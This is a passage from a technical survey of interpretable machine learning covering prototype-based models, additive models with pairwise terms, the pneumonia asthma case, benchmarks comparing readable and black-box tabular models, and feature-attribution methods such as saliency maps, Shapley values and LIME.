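Kim, Rudin and Shah compared the Bayesian Case Model with Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), a widely used topic model. LDA also lets each observation mix several clusters, but it has no prototypes and describes a cluster only by probabilities, such as how often each word occurs in it. Because LDA treats the features within a cluster as independent, an LDA model of faces could easily produce eyes and a nose that overlap. The Bayesian Case Model rarely would, because it tends to copy the important features together from a real face.

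The experiments used 256-pixel pictures of handwritten digits and online discussion messages from the 20 Newsgroups collection. A separate classifier predicted the label, such as "7", from the cluster output of either the Bayesian Case Model or LDA. On samples of these data, the Bayesian Case Model did as well as LDA or better. It reached 77 per cent accuracy with 70 pictures of each digit, whereas LDA reached 76 per cent with the full set. LDA's accuracy on the full newsgroup collection was 68 per cent.

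These results show that the model with prototypes performed no worse than LDA, but LDA is a modest standard. By 1998, neural networks had already recognised about 99 per cent of the digits in another well-known collection. LDA was also the only other model tested. Both models started from cluster labels of which half were correct, and an analyst with unlabelled data would not have those labels.

The separate classifier also limits what the prototypes explain. The classifier, a support vector machine, computes a weighted sum of an observation's cluster shares. If a bank used this arrangement to predict defaults, it could show an applicant the typical borrowers she resembles, but her prediction would depend on weights that the prototypes do not explain. Kim, Rudin and Shah also tried a more direct method, which matches each observation to a single prototype and gives it that prototype's label,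 so the prototype is a real reason for the prediction.

Users must also choose the number of clusters in advance. Kim, Rudin and Shah used ten for the digits, where the right number is obvious, but it is seldom obvious for borrowers. The researchers note that a known extension would infer the number from the data, but they did not test it.

### Sorting recipes

To test whether people understood the clusters, Kim, Rudin and Shah showed 24 participants the ingredients of recipes, without names or instructions, and asked which of four to six clusters each recipe belonged to. Each participant answered eight questions that described each cluster by the ingredients of its prototype and eight that used the same number of top ingredients from LDA. Half of the participants saw the prototypes first.

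Participants chose correctly 85.9 per cent of the time with prototypes and 71.3 per cent with LDA, a statistically significant difference (chi-squared = 12.15, p < 0.001). The chi-squared value matches a test that treats all 384 answers as independent (165 of 192 correct with prototypes, 137 of 192 with LDA). But each participant gave 16 answers, so the p-value is only approximate. Participants took about 32 seconds per question with either kind of description and did not clearly prefer one, so they apparently did not notice that they did better with prototypes.

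A likely reason for the difference is that the prototype's ingredients belong to one real dish, while LDA's top ingredients may never occur together. The participants never saw which features were important, so the experiment did not test that half of the model's explanation. It also measured whether people could recognise a group, which is easier than judging whether a decision about someone is right.

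### Letting users edit the groups

Data can often be grouped in several equally good ways. A shop might group its customers by what they buy or by where they live, and only its managers know which is more useful. *iBCM* (Kim, Glassman and colleagues, 2015) presents an interactive version of the model that lets users choose. The Human Propelled Machine Learning workshop had called for this kind of human involvement. Users can make another observation the prototype of a cluster, or mark a feature as important or unimportant. They can do this without knowing machine learning, but they need to know the data.

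With each edit, users indicate whether they are "somewhat confident" or "very confident". An edit by a very confident user is final. If a somewhat confident user marks a feature as important, the program only raises the feature's prior probability q from 0.8, and the data can outweigh the edit. In that case the program displays a message about the conflict and invites the user to repeat the edit with more confidence.

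The program then has to find clusters that fit the edit. If it resumed sampling from the old solution, it might stay close to it, so it first assigns every observation that shares the prototype's value on the edited feature to the prototype's cluster, and assigns the rest to clusters at random. Sampling continues from there, so the result reflects both the user's edit and the data.

Kim, Glassman and colleagues showed 24 participants sets of shapes that could be grouped equally well by form, pattern or colour. Participants described the grouping they wanted, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the original model's clusters matched it. They then edited the clusters and rated the result. The ratings improved significantly on all eight sets, which differed in the number of features and clusters.

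The improvement is unsurprising, since the original model had no information about what the participants wanted. The study also didn't compare the tool with any other editing tool. Kim, Glassman and colleagues report values between 6.08 and 6.13 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, but 24 pairs of ratings cannot give more than √24, or about 4.9. They must have used a different test or more ratings than they describe.

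In a pilot study closer to real work, three teachers of introductory Python used the program to group students' solutions before writing a grading scheme and comments. They reported that they could give feedback on more of the submissions than with two displays they could not edit, and one liked having three prototypes to start from "instead of endless stream". But a single odd solution in a cluster confused them, and they wanted features that described the structure of the code, not just its keywords.

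### Prototypes inside neural networks

The Bayesian Case Model compares observations one feature at a time. This works for ingredients but poorly for photographs, where moving a bird slightly to the left changes almost every pixel. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that learns what to compare. The network turns a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit into a code of 40 numbers and measures the distance from this code to each of 15 prototype codes. It then uses a weighted sum of the distances to identify the digit. During training, one penalty keeps every prototype close to the code of some real digit, and another keeps the code of every real digit close to some prototype. A second part of the network turns the prototype codes back into pictures that people can view.

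The network classified 99.22 per cent of new digits correctly, compared with 99.23 per cent for an ordinary network of similar size. Its weighted sum works directly on the prototypes, so they are part of the reason for every answer, whereas the support vector machine was added to the clusters afterwards. But the method failed to produce realistic pictures of prototypes for natural photographs.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, solved that problem with ProtoPNet, the prototypical part network, and named the Bayesian Case Model as a close relative. ProtoPNet compares parts of a picture, such as a bird's head, instead of the whole. It identifies 200 species of bird in four steps:

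1. An ordinary image network divides the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and gives each patch a code.
2. ProtoPNet measures the squared distance d² from each patch to each of 2,000 prototypes, ten per species.
3. It turns the distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny number, and keeps the score of the best-matching patch for each prototype.
4. It multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the answer.

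A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head patch scored 6.5 against a prototype of that species' head, and the wing patch scored 4.4 against a prototype wing. The user sees each patch next to the prototype it matched.

During training, the prototypes can at first take any code. ProtoPNet then replaces each one with the code of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so it can show the prototype as a piece of a real picture. Chen and colleagues proved that this replacement does not change a correct and fairly confident answer if the prototypes do not move far. Depending on the image network it was built on, ProtoPNet was between 3.5 percentage points less accurate and 2.9 points more accurate than the same network without prototypes.

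### Patches that look alike only to the network

The sum in the fourth step is as easy to follow as a medical score. But the similarity scores come from the image network, which remains a black box. The user can see that the head scored 6.5 but not why, and has to assume the two patches are similar in a way people would recognise.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that this assumption can fail in both directions. They altered a photograph of a bird with noise too faint for people to see. A prototype of a bird's head, which had matched the head in the photograph, then matched the bird's stomach with an even higher score. The network still named the right species, but its explanation no longer made sense.

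Second, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half of the species as JPEG files, which leaves faint traces. When they gave the network an uncompressed photograph of one of these species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the two versions looked almost the same to people. The network had evidently learned to use the compression traces, but its explanations still showed only pairs of bird parts. The same could happen in medicine if the pictures of sick and healthy patients came from different machines. They found that training ProtoPNet on altered pictures made it more robust but less accurate.

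Such tests change the pictures on purpose. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) used ordinary pictures and asked 50 people in each study to rate how similar the matched patches were. Sunnie Kim, who led this Princeton group, is not the Been Kim of the Bayesian Case Model. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, people's ratings had practically no relation to the model's scores (correlation 0.06). For ProtoPNet, the study found no significant relation either. However, the reported p-values are typical of a calculation on about ten points, which could easily miss a moderate relation.

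*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the HIVE study for asking participants to grade a vague quality on a fine scale, which produces unreliable answers, and for not showing them the similarity scores that the models use. These objections cast more doubt on the exact figures than on the general finding, since Hoffmann and colleagues found the same gap without asking anyone for a rating.

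### Repairs up to 2026

Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on such models and listed the gap in similarity as still unsolved. They also found that training the same model again can produce different prototypes, an example of the Rashomon effect. They list slow and unstable training, redundant prototypes and lower accuracy among the reasons people seldom use these models in practice.

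*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) makes prototype explanations clearer by noting whether colour, shape, texture, contrast or saturation made an image patch resemble the prototype. These notes are post-hoc explanations of one step in an otherwise readable model.

Some methods let users correct the prototypes, as the interactive Bayesian Case Model does. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) deals with prototypes that mix two things, such as a bird's head and its wing. The user sorts the image patches that match such a prototype into two groups, and the program copies the prototype and trains each copy on one group. In a study, 54 participants saw the ten prototypes that seemed most mixed in each of three sets of pictures. They judged 80 to 88 per cent of the prototypes they edited to be more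 consistent after the split. Accuracy on birds stayed at 84.3 per cent, but on artificial pictures it fell as the number of splits grew.

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) made the matches more stable. Its model first learns a fixed list of codes from the training pictures, and its prototypes have to come from this list. When a test altered parts of the pictures that should not matter, ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 76.4 to 68.2 per cent, while ProtoQuant's fell only from 87.9 to 86.2. The location of the matches still shifted, in one version about as much as in an older model. Stable matches are not necessarily ones that people would make, and the test did not involve people. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) did not involve people either. It reports prototypes about 17 per cent closer to the input than the best rival's, according to automatic measures of visual similarity.

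Two other projects of 2026 did test people. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), prototypes helped users predict when a simulated driver would fail, though the users did not feel more confident. In *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), 120 people looked at a prototype and picked the matching region of a new picture from four options. They were right 69 per cent of the time with DisParQ, compared with 60 and 53 per cent for two rival methods and 25 per cent for guessing.

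DisParQ assigns each location in a picture to exactly one of 1,024 learned parts, and uses at most 16 of them per picture. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it reached 83.2 per cent accuracy, 0.2 points below the network it builds on. ProtoPNet adds up scores, but DisParQ combines the parts with a small neural network, so the program has to remove a part and measure how the answer changes to find out how much that part contributed. Pardyl and colleagues warn that a part can be easy to recognise and still be a bad reason for the answer, as the snow was in the pictures of wolves.

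## Whether readable models are less accurate

Many engineers believe that making a model more readable always makes it less accurate. This belief combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the best readable model predicts less accurately than the best model of any kind. The second is that finding a good readable model takes more computing or expert work than most organisations can manage.

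The claim about accuracy is partly true by definition. Readable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them can't beat the best model overall, and the open question is how far behind it is. Bertsimas and colleagues call the difference the price of interpretability. They write c(m) for the error of a model m and L(m) for how hard the model is to read, measured for instance by its number of features, and solve

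minimise c(m) subject to L(m) ≤ ℓ.

Raising the limit ℓ allows more models, so the lowest error falls or stays the same. In their example about children's ages, the figures imply that leaving out weight raises the lowest error from 0.25 to 0.42, an increase of 0.17. The calculation assumes that the computer finds the best model for each value of ℓ. In practice, training can miss that model, or a complex model can fit chance patterns in the training data, so a readable model is sometimes more accurate on new cases.

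### Additive models with pairwise terms

In a linear model, ten more years of age add as much risk at 30 as at 80. A generalised additive model instead gives each feature a curve, which can stay flat until 50 and then climb. Linear models are a special case, and so are scoring systems, as the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* points out. But a sum of curves cannot represent features that act together. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore added terms for selected pairs of features:

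g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

- E[y] is the expected outcome. If y is 1 for death and 0 for survival, it is the probability of death.
- g is the link function. For a probability p it is usually the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which lets the sum take any value while p stays between 0 and 1.
- β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone.
- fᵢ is the curve for feature i, which people can read as a graph.
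- fᵢⱼ is a surface for features i and j, which people can read as a heat map.

Lou and colleagues named these models GA²Ms. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* lists them under their newer name, explainable boosting machines or EBMs. Training builds up the curves in small steps:

1. The program sorts the values of each feature into up to 256 bins with equal numbers of cases. All curves start flat.
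2. It takes one feature, cuts its range in a few places and works out the average remaining error in each piece. It then moves the curve a little way towards those averages.
3. It does the same for the other features and goes round again until the predictions stop improving.
4. It freezes the curves and fits the surfaces to the errors that remain.

Before the last step, the program has to choose the pairs of features. A data set with 5,000 features has more than 12 million pairs, too many to fit a surface for each. Lou and colleagues rank them with a quick test called FAST. For each pair, it cuts each feature's range once, sorting the cases into four boxes, and predicts the average remaining error in each box. It tries all positions for the cuts and records the smallest sum of squared errors. The pairs that remove the most error go into the model.

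If borrowers default when exactly one of two features is present, both curves stay flat, and the remaining error is 0.5 for borrowers who default and −0.5 for the others. The four boxes, one for each combination of the features, separate the two groups perfectly and reduce the squared error from 0.25 per borrower to 0.

On 10,000 artificial cases, FAST ranked ten of the 11 truly interacting pairs of features at the top. It took about ten seconds, including the time to fit the curves, while one of the two most accurate rival methods took almost a week. It does worse when there are many pairs and few cases. With 100 features, it needed about a million cases to rank the pairs well.

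Lou and colleagues compared four kinds of model on ten data sets. The table gives average errors relative to the model with curves only:

| | Linear or logistic regression | Curves only | Curves and pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks with a numerical outcome | 1.52 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Five tasks with two classes | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Adding the pairs nearly closed the gap with random forests, and the model with pairs was more accurate on three of the ten data sets. On a letter-recognition task it was clearly less accurate, with an error rate of 8.6 per cent against 6.2 for the random forest. Some of these models had 1,000 surfaces, so a reader could look up what any one term did but could not take in the whole model. In Lipton's terms, such a model is decomposable but not simulatable.

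### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another program in the project, which learned readable rules, had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below that of other patients.

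The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as training without the asthma feature, but they did not know which similar patterns the networks contained. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive care. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

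Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on one of the project's data sets. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9 per cent) died, and has 46 features, including age, blood tests and X-ray findings. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. A second task was to predict who would be back in hospital within 30 days, with 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 for testing and 3,956 features. The AUCs were:

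| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost, a black box of boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model, curves and pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The additive model with pairs beat boosted trees on pneumonia and practically tied with them on readmission. Its small lead over logistic regression on pneumonia arose partly because logistic regression used ranges that doctors had chosen by hand, such as ages 55 to 63. The additive model lost about 0.01 when it had to use the same ranges. The table doesn't include a neural network, but neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which would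 put them roughly level with the additive model.

The pneumonia model has 46 curves and ten surfaces, each of which adds to or subtracts from a patient's log-odds of dying. A baseline risk of 10 per cent corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If a patient has both and her other terms add up to zero, her log-odds are −0.85 and her risk is 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or about 30 per cent.

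The asthma term was negative, as in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues write that a user can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the predictions as a whole. The graphs also showed patterns that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The heart rate curve had an odd shape because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Someone had evidently recorded these as 0, for "normal".

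Test accuracy does not reveal the asthma problem, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. Repairing the model therefore probably lowers its AUC a little while making it safer. The repair also requires medical knowledge, since the data can show little about what happens to such patients without that care. Deleting one term may not be enough, because related features can carry part of the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting any of the model's curves as causal.

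The readmission model has over 4,000 terms, too many to inspect one by one, but the program can sort them by how much each adds to a single patient's risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93 per cent, the four largest terms all counted earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. The list is faithful because the program adds up exactly these numbers to make the prediction, though a list of six terms still leaves out thousands of smaller ones.

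### Rudin's argument of 2019

In 2019 Rudin turned results like these into a general case against black boxes in high-stakes decisions. It concerns structured data, meaning tables whose features have a plain meaning, such as age or number of arrests. The argument runs as follows:

1. A finite set of records usually allows many different models to predict almost as well as the best one. In other words, the Rashomon set is large.
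2. If the models in a large Rashomon set differ enough in their predictions, simpler functions can probably approximate some of them closely.
3. A readable model that is about as accurate as the best black box therefore probably exists.
4. Finding it can be hard, but it is usually feasible, and the work costs less than flawed decisions about people's health or freedom.
5. Adding a post-hoc explanation to a black box is no substitute, because the explanation may be unfaithful.
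6. High-stakes decisions on structured data therefore do not need black boxes.

Rudin acknowledged that it is a conjecture that where many models are accurate, some will be simple. If it is right, accurate readable models should turn up in many fields, and she offered several examples. The short rule lists for reoffending were as accurate as COMPAS. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for a black box with explanations, but a readable additive model predicted just as well. The stroke list also came close to a less readable model, with an AUC within 0.02 of a random forest's.

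Older evidence supports this. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of data sets. For example, if always guessing the most common class gives 30 per cent errors and a complex model gives 10 per cent, a simple model with 90 per cent of that improvement gives 12 per cent. Whether those two extra errors per hundred people matter depends on the decision.

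The third step also depends on how accurate the best black box is. When someone invents a more accurate one, the accuracy required to be in the Rashomon set rises, and the readable models may drop out. Rudin took boosted trees as the standard, which was reasonable for tabular data in 2019.

### Images, ready-made features and expert labour

Some data, such as images, sound and language, lack readable features. A single pixel or sound sample means little to a person. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) argue that restricting a model's form leaves fewer models to choose from and can lower accuracy. They recommend readable models where the underlying relationship is fairly simple. For complex data such as images, they prefer a black box with an explanation added afterwards.

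Rudin replied that designers can build some readability into image models too, and gave a prototype network as an example. But such networks still rely on a black box for their similarity scores, so her example shows only that a partly readable model can be accurate.

Even tables depend on someone preparing the features. The pneumonia data had a feature for a collapsed lung because someone had already read the X-ray. An additive model given only the pixels would have had no useful features to draw curves for. Rudin limited her claim to data with meaningful features, which an analyst has often prepared. When a black box could have used the raw data, comparing it with a readable model therefore leaves out the work of preparing the features the readable model needs.

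Rudin conceded that readable models can also take considerable effort to build and that many organisations have no analysts trained to build them, but she argued that the effort can be worthwhile. In her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. But reading the models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

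That reply is strongest when the organisation that pays for the work is also the one harmed by mistakes. It is weaker for a company that sells risk scores to courts, because defendants are the ones who spend extra months in prison when a score is wrong. Rudin therefore suggested a rule that would make sellers of black-box models report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the difference in accuracy is worth accepting.

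### Comparisons on tables in 2025 and 2026

The broadest current test is a public leaderboard that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial data and tables without a real prediction task. Each remaining data set has between 500 and 250,000 training cases. They tested most models with up to 200 settings, and the designers of the EBM helped choose its settings.

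The strongest new models for tabular data are pretrained, often on huge numbers of artificial tables. Such a model takes the labelled rows of a new table as part of its input and predicts the missing outcomes without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) studied one family of these models and found some structure inside them, but it reports that researchers still understand very little about how the models compute predictions.

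By late 2026 the leaderboard had 99 entries, which Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) list in *TabAbax*. It ranks them by Elo, a rating borrowed from chess in which a lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91 per cent of data sets. A second measure, called improvability, is easier to translate into accuracy. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines it as

(error of this model − error of the best model) / error of this model,

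averaged over the data sets. The last column below applies each average to an imaginary task on which the best model has an AUC of 0.90, counting the error as the distance from 1:

| Model | Elo | Improvability | AUC on the imaginary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, pretrained | 1,957 | 4.4% | 0.895 |
| CatBoost, boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% | 0.880 |
| EBM, curves and pairs | 1,254 | 20.6% | 0.874 |
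| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% | 0.871 |
| Linear models | 988 | 33.8% | 0.849 |

The EBM still beats random forests, which its predecessor nearly beat in 2013. Its error is about 5 per cent higher than CatBoost's, and CatBoost would be more accurate on about 70 per cent of data sets. Its error is about 20 per cent higher than Kumo-Tabular's, and Kumo-Tabular would be more accurate on almost all of them. So if the margin for the Rashomon set is 10 per cent, a typical EBM falls inside the set when compared with boosted trees but outside it when compared with the best pretrained model.

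Pretrained models also beat boosted trees in other comparisons. *TabTune* (2025) reports a lead of 2 to 4 percentage points in accuracy, and in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN scored 0.854 on average over 49 data sets, compared with 0.828 for the boosted trees of XGBoost. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost, the strongest conventional model, on 13 of 14 data sets about loan defaults. The fair-lending paper's suggestion that black boxes are probably no more accurate on such data now looks doubtful.

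Readable models have also improved. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network for tabular data that it describes as fully interpretable. The network matched XGBoost on two data sets, scored slightly lower on three others, and beat most older readable models. It has not been included in a comparison as broad as TabArena.

The leaderboard may overstate the accuracy of an EBM small enough for someone to read in an afternoon, because TabArena averages at least eight trained models for each EBM entry and sets no limit on the number of terms. TabArena also has no entries for rule lists or whole-number scores. On the other hand, its datasets are fixed, so it cannot measure what an analyst gains by reading a model and correcting the data, as Rudin's team did in New York.

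### The gap by kind of data

For tables with a yes-or-no outcome, such as death, default or reoffending, readable models are only slightly less accurate than boosted trees. On TabArena's classification tasks, the EBM's error was about 4 per cent higher than CatBoost's. Pretrained models have a larger lead over readable ones, often getting a few more cases per hundred right. A hospital or bank therefore now has to choose between readability and accuracy, and the asthma rule is a reason not to decide on test accuracy alone.

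Readable models lose more accuracy when the outcome is a number, such as a price or the size of a loss, than when it is a category. For numerical outcomes, the EBM's error was about 7 per cent above CatBoost's. Linear models' error was about 45 per cent above CatBoost's, compared with about 20 per cent for classification. Replacing straight lines with curves recovers most of the lost accuracy, so if a linear model is too inaccurate, it makes sense to try an additive one before a black box.

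Simple models compare better with complex ones on more varied data sets. Cheng and colleagues also report results for BeyondArena, a suite of 142 data sets that includes tasks where the new cases come from a later period or from different groups. LightGBM's boosted trees would beat linear models on about 80 per cent of these data sets, compared with 92 per cent on TabArena. This may be because patterns that only a complex model can detect are less likely to hold in later periods or different groups, although the two suites also differ in other ways.

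For raw images, sound and text, no fully readable model comes close to the accuracy of the best black boxes. Prototype networks stay accurate by using a black box for their first stage, and additive models need someone to supply the features. The claim that good readable models take too much work to find is also truer for these data than for tables. Computers can now routinely fit an additive model to a table, and most of the effort goes into having an expert check its curves.

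## Explaining one decision by the contribution of each feature

A bank or hospital that uses a black-box model for its extra accuracy still has to explain individual decisions. The usual way is to give each feature a number, called its contribution, that measures its part in one prediction. In *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014) start with linear models, where a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]). In their example, the model is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4 and both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 1/3, the contributions are 1 and −1, so they cancel and the output equals the average output, 4.

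A black box has no such terms, so any method for explaining its decisions must first define what a contribution is, and several definitions are reasonable.

### Gradients and saliency maps

One definition is the slope of the output, meaning how fast it changes when the feature changes slightly. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, used the gradient of the predicted probability p at the case x₀,

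η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀,

which is a list with one slope for each feature. A positive slope means that a small increase in the feature raises the probability.

Baehrens and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations from counts of 142 substructures. Chemists already knew ten substructures that tend to cause mutations and five that counteract them. When they ranked all 142 by average slope over 4,512 compounds, nine of the ten came near the top and the five came near the bottom. Epoxides usually make a compound mutagenic, but chemists had known since 1983 that steroids are an exception. The epoxide slope was just below zero for almost all the steroids with epoxides, which a single ranking for all compounds would not have shown.

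Gradients fail as explanations where the model's output is flat. Suppose a bank's model outputs only yes or no and accepts everyone who earns at least 30,000. For an applicant who earns 20,000, a small raise changes nothing, so the slope is zero even though income is the only feature the model uses. For classifiers that output only a class, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth function to the classifier's answers and used the slopes of that function instead. Two classifiers that always give the same answers therefore get the same explanation, even if they work differently inside.

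Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied gradients to images. Their network computes a score S_c(I) for each class c, and near a given picture I₀ the score is roughly linear:

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient of S_c at I₀.

A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, produces all the slopes. A saliency map makes a pixel brighter the larger its slope, ignoring the sign. In a colour picture, each pixel has three values, and the map uses the largest of their three slopes. The bright pixels are those where a small change moves the score most.

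The maps were good enough to help locate objects in photographs. In a 2013 contest for this task, a method based on them had an error of 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner. The method was trained only on the pictures' labels, whereas the winner was also trained on the marked positions of objects.

A saliency map shows where changing a picture would affect the network's output, but not what the network does with that part of the picture. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes two nearly identical saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute".

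### Averaging over orders

A gradient measures the effect of one feature at a time, as did earlier methods that replaced one feature's value and recorded how the prediction changed. This gives wrong results when features act together. Under the bank's "or" rule, for example, neither condition seemed to influence the refusal of an applicant who met both.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore considered every combination of features, an approach they had begun in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010). Let v(Q) be the output one would expect on knowing only the features in the set Q:

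v(Q) = E[f(X) | Xᵢ = xᵢ for every i in Q].

With no features known, this is the model's average output. With all of them known, it is the actual output f(x). Now imagine learning the features one by one and crediting each change in the expected output to the feature just learned. The credits always add up to the difference between the output and the average, but a feature's share depends on when its turn comes. To remove that dependence, one averages over all n! orders in which n features can become known:

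φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(Pre ∪ {i}) − v(Pre)], summed over all orders,

where Pre is the set of features that come before i. Many orders have the same set Q before i, because the features in Q can come in |Q|! different orders and those after i in (n − |Q| − 1)! orders. Collecting these gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = Σ |Q|! (n − |Q| − 1)! / n! × [v(Q ∪ {i}) − v(Q)], summed over all sets Q without i.

This is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players. No other division meets all four of these conditions:

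- The shares add up to the total.
- A feature that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Two features that always make the same difference get equal shares.
- If two games are added together, so are the shares.

Suppose the two conditions of the "or" rule are independent and each holds for half of all applicants. The average output, counting a refusal as 1, is then 0.75. For an applicant who meets both conditions, whichever condition is considered first raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each condition a contribution of 0.125.

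Thirty features form more than a billion sets, and computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes. Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate them by sampling:

1. Pick a random order of the features and a random person from the data.
2. Build a mixed case that has the applicant's values for feature i and everything before it, and the random person's values for the rest.
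3. Build a second mixed case that differs only in taking feature i from the random person too.
4. Subtract the model's output for the second case from its output for the first.
5. Repeat many times and average the differences.

Quadrupling the number of repetitions halves the typical error. The procedure assumes that the features vary independently, so it may query the model about people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment.

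### A contribution of −0.25

In the earlier example, borrowers default when exactly one of two features, F and G, is present, and all four combinations are equally common. A model outputs 1 for default and 0 for repayment, so its average output is 0.5. For a borrower with both features, the output is 0, which leaves a difference of −0.5 to divide between F and G. Knowing only one of her features leaves the expected output at 0.5.

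| Order | Change on learning F | Change on learning G |
|---|---|---|
| F, then G | 0 | −0.5 |
| G, then F | −0.5 | 0 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Without F, the borrower's prediction would jump from 0 to 1, but she will probably take this to mean that F lowers her risk a little, and that the model would put it at 0.25 without F. For someone with F and not G, F contributes +0.25, though she may conclude that F is a good sign in general. Across everyone who has F, its contributions average zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko summarise a model by plotting such averages, with a separate line for the spread of the effects. Here the line of averages would be flat for both features, and only the spread would show that they matter, although together they determine every prediction.

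The figure of −0.25 correctly measures how far learning about F moves the expected output, averaged over both orders, but applicants rarely want to know that.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, returned to the neighbourhood of a single case, but with bigger changes than a gradient considers. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), first describes the case in parts that people recognise and that can be on or off, such as the words of a text or patches of a picture. The black box may use quite different inputs. LIME then works as follows:

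1. It switches off random parts, by deleting words or greying out patches, to make thousands of variants of the case.
2. It records the black box's output for each variant.
3. It gives each variant z a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance from the original case x and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. It selects at most K parts and fits a weighted sum of them to the recorded outputs.

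In general terms, LIME chooses the explanation g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), with L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the black box, z′ lists which parts of the variant are on, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, which is infinite when g uses more than K parts. The coefficients of g are the contributions. With 5,000 variants, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

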